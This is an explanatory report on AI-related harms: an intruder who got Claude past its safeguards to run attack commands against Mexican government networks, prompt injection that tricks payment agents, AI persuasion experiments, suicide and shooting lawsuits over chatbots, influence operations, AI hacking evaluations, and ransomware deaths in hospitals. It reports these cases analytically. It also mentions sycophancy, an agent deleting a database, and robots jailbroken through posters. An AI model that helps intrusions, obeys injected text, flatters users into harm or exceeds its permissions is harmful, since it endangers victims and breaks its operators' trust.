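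Gambit found the attack because the intruder had left records of it publicly accessible, including long conversations with Claude. Claude refused some requests but, according to Gambit, eventually carried out thousands of commands on government networks. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* puts Claude's share of the remote commands at about 75 per cent. The intruder also consulted OpenAI's models for advice. OpenAI says its tools refused the attempts to misuse them, which is hard to reconcile with Gambit's account.

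A person was involved throughout, choosing the government as a target and repeatedly asking where else to find identity records. Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, said that the AI produced thousands of reports telling the human operator which systems to attack next and which credentials to use. Although the AI was directing the person in this way, the person could still have stopped at any point, so the attack resembles the 2025 espionage campaign more than the break-in at Hugging Face.

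Some details of the attack remain unsettled. Gambit first described about a month of activity, and later described two and a half months and nine agencies, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. That article attributes the attack to a small group, while SC Media attributes it to a single hacker. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that its systems were affected. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to want attention. But Anthropic investigated the claims, confirmed that the intruder had got past Claude's safeguards, and banned the accounts.

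The figure of 195 million can't be a count of separate living people, because Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants. Tax registers also contain companies and people who have died, and the same person may appear more than once. Even so, the stolen files may include a large part of the adult population.

Nobody has shown what the intruder did with the stolen records. They could help a fraudster with the first stage, finding out who has money. A caller who already knows someone's address and tax number also sounds much more like a real official. Victims of such a call may never connect it with the breach.

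### What if the customer's own software pays?

Some people now let AI agents shop or pay bills for them, which could remove the last human intermediary from an authorised payment fraud. A criminal would have to deceive only the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. The customer would learn of the payment afterwards.

Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* reports that the security company Zscaler found live attempts in July to do this. In Zscaler's controlled tests, four of 26 AI models made payments they should not have made. The tests don't show how often such attacks succeed against ordinary customers, who may use other models and may have to confirm a payment. Callsign sells identity checks to banks, so it benefits if banks worry about these attacks.

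Callsign says banks can recognise fraud from a customer's behaviour, because someone on the phone to a fraudster may hesitate, switch between windows or type unusually slowly. It says an AI agent shows none of these signs, whether or not it is doing what its owner wants.

Banks are still working out how to respond to AI agents. In American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming. Banks need to be ready*, Mazor, an executive at the fraud detection company BioCatch, describes three options for a bank: accept all agents, block them all, or let those that seem well-intentioned act within limits, such as a payment of up to $100. Some banks are blocking all agents for now. BioCatch's system asks the customer whether they have authorised the agent, then passes its approval to the bank.

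Such a question would help against a criminal's agent. It would do little against prompt injection, because the customer did authorise the agent and will say so. A limit helps in both cases. It would have prevented the Arup fraud, in which transfers averaged well over a million dollars. But it protects society less than it protects any single customer. One hidden instruction that made 10,000 agents send $100 each would still bring in $1 million, although the criminal would need somewhere to put the money.

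Blocking all AI agents is simple, but customers may get around the block by giving an agent their own login, as Perplexity's users did with Amazon. The bank could not then distinguish between the customer, the customer's agent and an intruder. A bank that gives agents separate, limited access can at least tell which payments were made by agents.

### How much of the money comes back?

How much victims get back depends mainly on how quickly they notice the fraud and how the money was sent. If someone reports a fraudulent bank transfer to IC3 soon enough, a team asks the receiving bank to freeze whatever is left, a process the FBI calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents in which criminals had tried to take a total of $1.16 billion, and it froze $679 million, or 58 per cent.

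For transfers within the United States, the rate was 61 per cent, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. Subtracting these cases from the total gives a lower rate, about 52 per cent, for transfers abroad. Results vary more between individual cases. In August 2025, a group of home buyers sent more than $449,000 to a fraudster who had posed as their lawyers, and the entire sum was still in the account when the request arrived.

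These rates make money lost to fraud look much easier to recover than it generally is, because the team takes on only cases with a reasonable chance of success. Its 3,900 incidents compare with more than a million complaints, and the $679 million is about 3 per cent of all losses reported to IC3 that year. Freezing money is also only the first step towards returning it. For the shared mule account, the US government went to court to have the money forfeited. When several victims have paid into one account, someone also has to decide how to divide what remains.

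Britain, by contrast, has required banks since October 2024 to reimburse victims of authorised payment fraud up to £85,000, as Callsign notes. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for money mules among its own customers. In the first three months, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, victims got back 86 per cent of the money lost in cases the rules covered.

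The rules protect individuals, very small businesses and small charities that make payments within the United Kingdom, and a bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent. Arup would have got nothing, because it is a large company and paid in Hong Kong. A victim who moves money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and sends it on from there usually gets nothing either, because the bank transfer went to an account they controlled.

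British reimbursement repays the victim in full, but the criminal normally keeps the money and the banks bear the loss, which they can pass on to their customers. The American freeze, when it works, recovers the money from the criminal. The British system is clearly better for victims, and it probably encourages banks to prevent more fraud. Critics worry that it also makes customers less careful, though few people would risk weeks of stress and a possible refusal just because a refund was likely.

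Cryptocurrency fits neither system well. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, no bank can recall it. Investigators can often trace the funds because the record of transfers is public, and an exchange can freeze any that reach it. But the criminal can move them through many wallets while the victim is still filling in a form. Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half the total.

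Other fraudsters then target desperate victims, posing as lawyers, officials or recovery firms that promise to recover the money for a fee. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about cryptocurrency recovery scams, with losses of $1.4 billion, although that sum may include what people had lost in the original fraud. An AI system could run these scams too, since they also consist mostly of sending patient, sympathetic messages to someone who wants to believe them.

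### Why can a password be replaced but not a leaked record?

A stolen password stops working once the owner changes it, because the computer then checks each login attempt against the new one. A bank can cancel a stolen card number in the same way. This makes an account fairly easy to recover, though changing the password may not be enough. An intruder who has connected their own device, as in the WhatsApp case, may stay connected until the owner finds and removes that device. The owner also can't take back what the intruder has already read or sent.

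A stolen tax record can't be reset like a password, because it describes a person's income, address and family, and those facts remain true after the theft. A government could in principle issue new identity numbers to everyone affected, at great expense, but it can't change their birth dates or their pasts. Nor can it retrieve every copy of the files, because nobody knows how many exist. In one extortion case that Anthropic describes, criminals put stolen data on a public website to press a technology company into paying. The data included hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. Banks can replace the cards, but even if the company had paid the ransom, it would have had only the criminals' word that they had deleted the rest.

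## Can a conversation with an AI system lead people to harm?

A language model without tools can only produce text, but people act on what they read. If a user stops taking his tablets because a chatbot gave him bad medical advice, he carries out the harmful act himself. In other cases, a user whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged harms someone close to him, such as a relative. Both users are human intermediaries, but they are weak safeguards because the conversation may have damaged the judgement they would need to stop, as in fraud.

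Manipulation is only one form of this influence. Persuasion, the broadest term, covers any attempt to change what people think or do through communication, including by giving them good reasons. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but most accounts describe it as influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it, for example by exploiting fear, loneliness or a wish for approval. It doesn't require a lie. A salesman who truthfully reminds a widower that nobody else has phoned him all week is manipulating him if the purpose is to sell him insurance.

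It is hard to establish whether a chatbot intends anything, so a more useful test is whether the influence would still work if the person understood how it worked. Unlike a sound argument, the salesman's remark mostly fails this test.

### Is AI more persuasive than expert humans?

AI systems seem to be more persuasive than people in text conversations with strangers. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, report four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. The persuader was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with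 an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of these debaters, 43 returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did slightly better the second time, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

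In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 fundraisers. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. The AI was therefore about three times as effective, though this ratio is rough because the fundraisers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

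A paid online sample can't show how people would respond in ordinary life. These participants had signed up for studies and agreed to the conversation, whereas most people can ignore a stranger who wants to discuss policy. Giving away part of a small bonus is very different from changing a vote or handing over savings. The human persuaders were strangers too, so the results don't show that an AI would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor. Fundraisers normally speak to people, so they may have been less persuasive when typing.

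The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI may therefore be no better at arguing than a good debater, only much faster, but nobody has to limit its speed outside an experiment.

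### Does a more persuasive AI tell fewer truths?

The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. This suggests that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one.

Participants were bad at telling false claims from true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). False claims also left participants feeling just as well informed as true ones did.

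*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This isn't inevitable, since some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. But if listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, a developer who trains a model only to persuade has no reason to expect it to stay accurate.

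### How long does the effect last?

Most of the persuasive effect fades within months. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. For the newer experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

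Some changes in belief may last longer. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. Nobody has yet shown what happens when people have persuasive conversations every week, which might sustain an effect that would otherwise fade.

The fading of a conversation's influence matters less when people act at once. The participants who gave to Save the Children did so minutes after the conversation. When they received a new bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation no longer detectably affected how much they gave, but the charity kept the first donation. Someone who does something dangerous an hour after talking to a chatbot may likewise have changed their mind by the following month, but the act may already have killed them.

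### What do the lawsuits over deaths claim?

Families in North America and Lebanon have sued chatbot companies over suicides and killings. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records published by an app maker, no court had found any such company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. The families' claims about the chatbots' role therefore remain allegations.

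Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had formed a deep attachment to chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the suit alleged the company had no proper safeguards against a relationship that drew him away from his family. It also alleged that the service failed to respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. Garcia told Congress that a chatbot had falsely presented itself as a licensed psychotherapist, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*.

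The defendants argued that the American constitution's protection of free speech ruled out all the claims, and that the app was not a "product" in the legal sense. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Moen quotes her as saying that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. This is more cautious than rejecting the free-speech argument, which news reports often say she did.

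She never had to decide, because Garcia and four other families settled with Character.AI and Google in January 2026, on secret terms. Garcia's case formally ended on 15 October. Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy three days earlier, though Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, notes that it also had serious trouble earning money. A settlement is not an admission of liability, and companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones.

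In *Raine*, the best-known case against OpenAI, Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT gave him harmful information, encouraged him and isolated him from the people close to him. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company says that he broke its terms of service, which forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. It also says that he had reported suicidal thoughts from the age of 11 and had told ChatGPT that people ignored his requests for help. The full conversations are under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's excerpts against them.

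A rule against discussing suicide gives little protection to a teenager in crisis, who is unlikely to be thinking about terms of service. His earlier history is a stronger defence, because it makes it harder to know what would have happened without the chatbot. But it doesn't show that the chatbot made no difference, and a person with such a history may be more easily harmed by a bad answer.

*Raine* is one of twelve cases that a San Francisco court agreed in February 2026 to handle together, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A minority of the cases involve children. Five of the eight cases described in the request to combine them concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

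More families have sued since. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, filed a claim in October. By their account, he had no history of mental illness and used ChatGPT only occasionally until January, when he began asking it about Stoic philosophy. They allege that it steered him towards nihilism over three months, and that nobody alerted them after he asked it directly about ending his life, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If they are right about his history, OpenAI could not use the defence it used in *Raine*. But that history comes from the family, and no court has tested it.

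### Can a chatbot company be responsible for violence against others?

Some lawsuits concern people who never used the chatbot. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions in the weeks before. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. The ruling addressed an argument about a parallel case in state court, so it did not settle whether ChatGPT caused or worsened the delusions, or whether they would have led to the killing anyway.

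The largest group of claims follows a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to the authorities, an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home and then five students and a teacher at the school. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's account eight months earlier for conversations about gun violence. The company closed the account but did not tell the police. The attacker opened another account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

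Seven families sued in April and 30 people who were at the school sued in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the police, but that public relations staff overruled them, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI calls this false and has asked to move the first seven cases to British Columbia. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that in November the company also argued that it should not have the duty to warn that psychotherapists have when a patient makes a credible threat.

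The claim about the police in the Tumbler Ridge case doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT persuaded anyone. Even if the attacker had decided to act before using it, the company may have held information that could have prevented the shooting. A duty to report would have drawbacks, though, because many people write violent things without meaning them. If a company reported all of them, police would visit many harmless users, and others would stop confiding in the chatbot.

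State governments have taken a third route by suing OpenAI themselves. Eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October 2026, as Florida had done in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse the company of telling the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They also cite sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, as evidence that OpenAI deliberately makes users dependent. Such claims may be easier to prove than a family's, because a state can challenge a misleading safety claim without showing what caused a particular death.

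Sycophancy also distinguishes these cases from the persuasion experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI which opinion to promote, and it pushed strangers towards that opinion for a quarter of an hour. In many of the lawsuits, the chatbot allegedly did nearly the opposite and went along as the user fell into delusion or despair over weeks or months, when a friend would have objected. A chatbot could do this even if it were bad at changing people's minds.

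### Do crisis conversations show that chatbots cause crises?

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the 800 million weekly users the company claimed at the time, this would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people in a week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure.

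People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, as they would to a helpline. Records of suicidal callers don't show that a helpline made them suicidal, and the same applies to a chatbot's conversations with distressed users. To find out whether chatbots make people worse, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who didn't use a chatbot, or who used a model that responds differently.

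Deaths among users raise the same problem. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world's population, about 72,000 of those 800 million would die by suicide every year even if chatbots had no effect, and some would have discussed it with ChatGPT beforehand. Tragic cases therefore can't establish that chatbots raise the number, and the lack of a visible rise can't establish that they don't. If chatbots increased the rate by 1 per cent, about 720 more users would die each year, which would be very hard to see in national statistics. Chatbots might also prevent deaths, which would be equally hard to see and would never lead to a lawsuit.

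A court examines the narrower question of whether a company acted carelessly and whether that contributed to one person's death. A record of the conversations can be strong evidence of what the software generated and what the company could have detected, but it is weaker evidence of what the person would otherwise have done.

### Have influence operations changed many minds?

The cases OpenAI has published so far show little sign that conversations with an AI system lead people to harm. A covert influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. To succeed, its operators have to produce material, get real people to see it, and change what those people think, and AI mainly helps with the first of these.

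OpenAI's reports from 2026 contain plenty of evidence about how people produce influence campaigns. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI banned. According to the *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage accounts on several social networks. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, describes accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute based in Israel.

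Reaching people was much harder. OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, whose lowest category is for activity that stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond its original audience. It gave that rating to one operation that mocked the Philippine president and had apparent links to China. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI concluded that AI-made content did not seem to determine how much engagement posts received, and that the popularity of the accounts posting them mattered more.

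Even a widely shared post may change no minds, since people often share what they already believe. None of these reports measures opinion before and after an operation, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

OpenAI also sees only part of each operation. Operators use several AI models at different points in their work, and if one refuses a request, they may turn to another. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The wider effort included thousands of fake accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026). Some of them reported dissidents' accounts to the platforms, which can silence critics without persuading any readers.

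OpenAI needs data centres and public goodwill, so it benefits if people associate criticism of AI with foreign propaganda. The fake accounts may well be part of real propaganda operations, but that doesn't discredit genuine critics.

### Can small effects add up?

Sceptics point out that people outside experiments have settled opinions and little attention to spare. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this objection, noting that how many people see a message varies far more than how persuasive each message is, so reach can matter more than persuasiveness. It is also hard to get people to take part in a 14-minute written debate without paying them. The usual reply is that an AI can hold millions of conversations at once, so even a tiny average effect could matter.

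An example with invented numbers shows where each side is right. Suppose a campaign uses fake accounts to message 10 million voters before an election. If 1 in 100 replies and has a proper conversation, the AI holds 100,000 conversations. If 2 in 100 of those people switch to the campaign's candidate from the other one, the campaign gains 2,000 voters and the margin shifts by 4,000 votes. If the conversations take place many months before the election and their effects fade as much as the attitude changes in the 2026 follow-up did, only about 300 of the 2,000 switches would remain.

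Now suppose that 10 million voters already ask a popular AI assistant about the election, and that its answers slightly favour one candidate. Each conversation is a tenth as effective as one with a fake account, so 2 in 1,000 people switch. Those 20,000 voters change the margin by 40,000 votes. That could change the winner of an election decided by 10,000 votes, which the fake accounts could not do even though they are more persuasive.

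The objection therefore applies strongly to outsiders who first have to find an audience, which fits the poor results of the operations OpenAI has described. It applies less to whoever controls an assistant that people already consult. Rival campaigns with equally good AI might also partly cancel each other out, whereas a slant in a widely used assistant would push all its users the same way, even if its developer didn't intend it. The assumed effect of 2 in 1,000 could easily be too high, because the experiments measured opinions on a scale, not votes.

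An AI assistant's benefits to some users can offset its harms to others only in the totals. If it talks one user out of suicide and encourages another, who then dies, the second user's family has still lost someone.

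## When does an attack through software injure people or break machines?

In the lawsuits over chatbots, the text always led to injury through a person's actions. Software can also hurt people without influencing anyone's actions. It can send a machine a wrong command, so that a furnace overheats or a car brakes on a motorway. It can also stop a service that people need to stay alive, such as the testing of a hospital's blood samples.

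In a factory, the operators watching the instruments can prevent injuries by stopping the process by hand. Dangerous plants usually also have a separate safety system that shuts the process down automatically if, say, the pressure gets too high. In a hospital, doctors and nurses can go back to pen and paper, and neighbouring hospitals can take its ambulances. None of these people carries out or approves a step in the attack, so they aren't human intermediaries, but an attack injures someone only if their efforts fail or come too late.

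### Commanding a machine wrongly

Faulty software can injure people without any attacker. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, killed or seriously injured six patients, according to PostQuantum's *History of Cyber-Kinetic Incidents and Research*. In rare situations, the screen showed the right settings when the machine was about to deliver a potentially fatal dose. The operator was supposed to catch such errors but knew only what the screen showed.

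The first documented deliberate case followed in 2000 in Maroochy Shire, Australia, where an engineer who had failed to get a job released hundreds of thousands of litres of raw sewage in revenge. In 2008 a teenager in Łódź, Poland, took control of the city's trams and injured passengers. In a case made public in 2014, hackers ruined a blast furnace at a German steel mill. Nobody has identified them, but they seem to have known industrial control systems well.

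Knowledge of the plant mattered in these attacks as much as access to it. PostQuantum also describes political hackers who in 2016 took control of hundreds of devices managing chemicals at a water treatment plant, but didn't understand the process well enough to do serious damage. Its claim that better-informed attackers could have caused mass casualties is hard to check, because the investigators never named the plant. Waterworks normally test their water, so staff would have had some chance of noticing a dangerous change.

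### Stuxnet and Triton

The two best-known attacks on industrial equipment required extensive human preparation. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It changed their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings, so the staff, like the Therac-25's operators, could not tell from their screens what the machines were doing. Outside analysts estimate that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. The attack is not known to have injured anyone.

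Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. The work took years, and the developers reportedly tested the program on real centrifuges of the type used at the plant. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so a human intermediary had to carry the program inside, perhaps unknowingly.

Triton, discovered in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, was potentially more dangerous because it targeted the safety system. The attackers seem to have made a mistake, and the safety system shut the plant down, which led to their discovery. Nobody was hurt. If they had disabled the system unnoticed, a later fault or a second attack could have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas. Investigators traced the intruders' presence in the company's network to about 2014. In 2022, American prosecutors announced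 charges against an employee of a Russian state research institute over the attack.

A well-funded team of specialists therefore spent years on each attack, and one of the two still failed. If AI could replace most of those specialists, many more groups could attempt similar attacks.

### What can AI do against industrial systems?

AISI tests this on "Cooling Tower", a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI warned at the time that the failure didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

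In May, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. It also completed a simulated attack on a company's office network in six of ten attempts, up from three in the April test, according to The Decoder. With so few attempts, luck could explain part of the change. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent.

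A model that succeeds in three attempts out of ten is still a serious concern, because an attacker can try again. But these simulations began after the attacker had got into the network. A real plant also has staff on shift who may notice that a pump sounds different or a valve has moved. And success in the simulation doesn't show that a model could have worked out how to break the centrifuges at Natanz without one to practise on.

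The trend in models' hacking ability may matter more than any single result. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth each year, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend. AISI does not yet know whether the latest results mark a new trend. The tasks are also narrow tests of hacking skill, and they provide little evidence of what models know about furnaces or chemicals.

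### Stopping a hospital

Attackers who stop a service need much less knowledge. Criminals who use ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until someone pays, don't have to understand medicine, or even target a hospital, to bring one to a standstill. The WannaCry ransomware spread worldwide in 2017 and infected more than 80 British hospitals, which diverted ambulances and cancelled operations, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*.

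*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the best evidence on deaths. It links a database of American ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021 with claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It examines patients who were already in hospital on the day staff discovered the attack. The hospital could not have selected these patients in response to the attack, as it could with later arrivals.

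Neprash and colleagues compared these patients with others who had left the same hospitals in the previous five weeks. Patients still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so a higher death rate among them would not by itself show that the attack caused deaths. The researchers therefore made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack, and subtracted the difference in death rates there from the difference at the attacked hospitals. They did this with two sets of comparison hospitals.

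| Comparison hospitals | Average death rate in hospital | Increase linked to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state | 3.74% | 1.27 percentage points |
| Hospitals that suffered an attack at least five weeks later | 3.64% | 1.40 percentage points |

The attacks therefore increased the death rate by 34 to 38 per cent, which is about one extra death for every 70 to 80 patients in hospital when an attack began. When an earlier version of the study came out, Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in hospital was still very unlikely.

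That earlier version, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, reports that in the first week of an attack, hospitals received 26 per cent fewer patients by ambulance and their income from outpatient scans fell by 44 per cent. Staff at one hospital chain said they were using paper for everything and could not see patients' histories or X-rays. During an attack in 2022, emergency nurses in Silverdale, Washington, reportedly called 911 because they had more patients than they could care for. Hospitals had as many clinicians at work as before the attacks, but those clinicians lacked their usual information. Patient numbers recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

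The increase in deaths is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The first estimate in the table could plausibly be between 0.4 and 2.1 points. Excluding the two largest attacks lowers it to 1.15 points and weakens the statistical evidence. McGlave and colleagues originally estimated only 0.77 points with the same kind of comparison hospitals. They also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some patients who died during an attack might otherwise have died at home soon afterwards. The 30-day measure may also miss a small real effect because many other things affect it.

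Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the patients who would have gone to the attacked one, and Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among people already in those hospitals. Nearby hospitals seem to have been an effective safeguard, but they would help less in the countryside, where the next hospital may be an hour away.

### How many people have died?

According to the security company Paubox, an earlier version of the study estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. This estimate fits the increases in mortality in that version if about 5,500 patients were in hospital when the attacks began. With the same number of patients, the increases in the published version would mean about 70 to 77 deaths. The uncertainty in the first increase alone would allow about 20 to 120.

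The total for the whole population is probably higher. The study covers only patients in traditional Medicare, so it leaves out children, most adults of working age and older people with private Medicare plans. The estimate also does not seem to include anyone who died in an ambulance on the way to a more distant hospital.

Statistics of this kind can't identify the victims. At least 200 of those 5,500 patients would have died anyway, and the claims data don't distinguish them from those who died because of an attack. An investigation of a single death can examine one patient closely, but it can't show how many other victims there were.

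On 3 June 2024, the criminal group Qilin used ransomware to attack Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) reports that the two worst-affected hospital trusts cancelled more than 10,000 appointments. One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly, and the trust's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. Qilin said it was sorry for the harm but denied blame.

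The attack delayed a test result, and the delay was one of several causes that contributed to the patient's death. The attack did not change any test result or interfere with any machine attached to the patient. The trust's public statement doesn't establish that the patient would have lived without the attack. The Health Service Journal counted nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack. Patients' care suffered in 170 of them, of which the journal classed one as severe harm, 14 as moderate and the rest as low.

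Other deaths are even harder to attribute. In 2020, news outlets reported that a woman in Germany had died because ransomware forced her ambulance to divert to a more distant hospital. Prosecutors later concluded that she would probably have died anyway. A lawsuit over a baby's death during another attack ended in a settlement, so no court decided what had caused the death.

Many cases probably go unreported, because an attack can also disable the system staff use to report mistakes. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, add that hospitals sometimes silence staff, and that staff may not know whom to tell. So they searched Reddit as well as the medical literature. They found 132 harms in 59 studies and another 184 in Reddit posts, including broken ward alarms and electronic doors that kept staff from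 reaching a patient in time. These figures don't show how many people were hurt, because a single entry may describe a danger to many people or one that hurt nobody, and few of the Reddit stories can be verified.

The American attacks took place before current AI agents existed, and people carried out the one in London. But AI agents have since done most of the work in large break-ins, including the one at the software provider with 200 affected customers. A hospital could also lose its records without any attacker if a programming agent deleted them, as one did with the PocketOS database.

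### Machines that software already drives

Attacks on cars can injure people more directly. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving it. PostQuantum reports that they helped the manufacturer fix the flaw in a recall, but warned that fixing one flaw would not stop a determined attacker.

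The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* describes worse but hypothetical attacks on self-driving cars, such as one that makes a car slow down when it should accelerate. The real injuries have come from errors. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Uber employee behind the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she had been looking at her phone. In October 2023, another driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped. It had no driver who could have noticed that she was underneath, and it dragged her about six metres as it pulled over.

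Robots controlled by language models can have the weaknesses of both. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania got three such robots to accept harmful orders that the models would normally refuse. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research group on robot safety, cite trials in which text on posters and bags bypassed robots' safeguards. They add that a model may recognise a danger when someone describes it but fail to act safely when it encounters that danger in a room.

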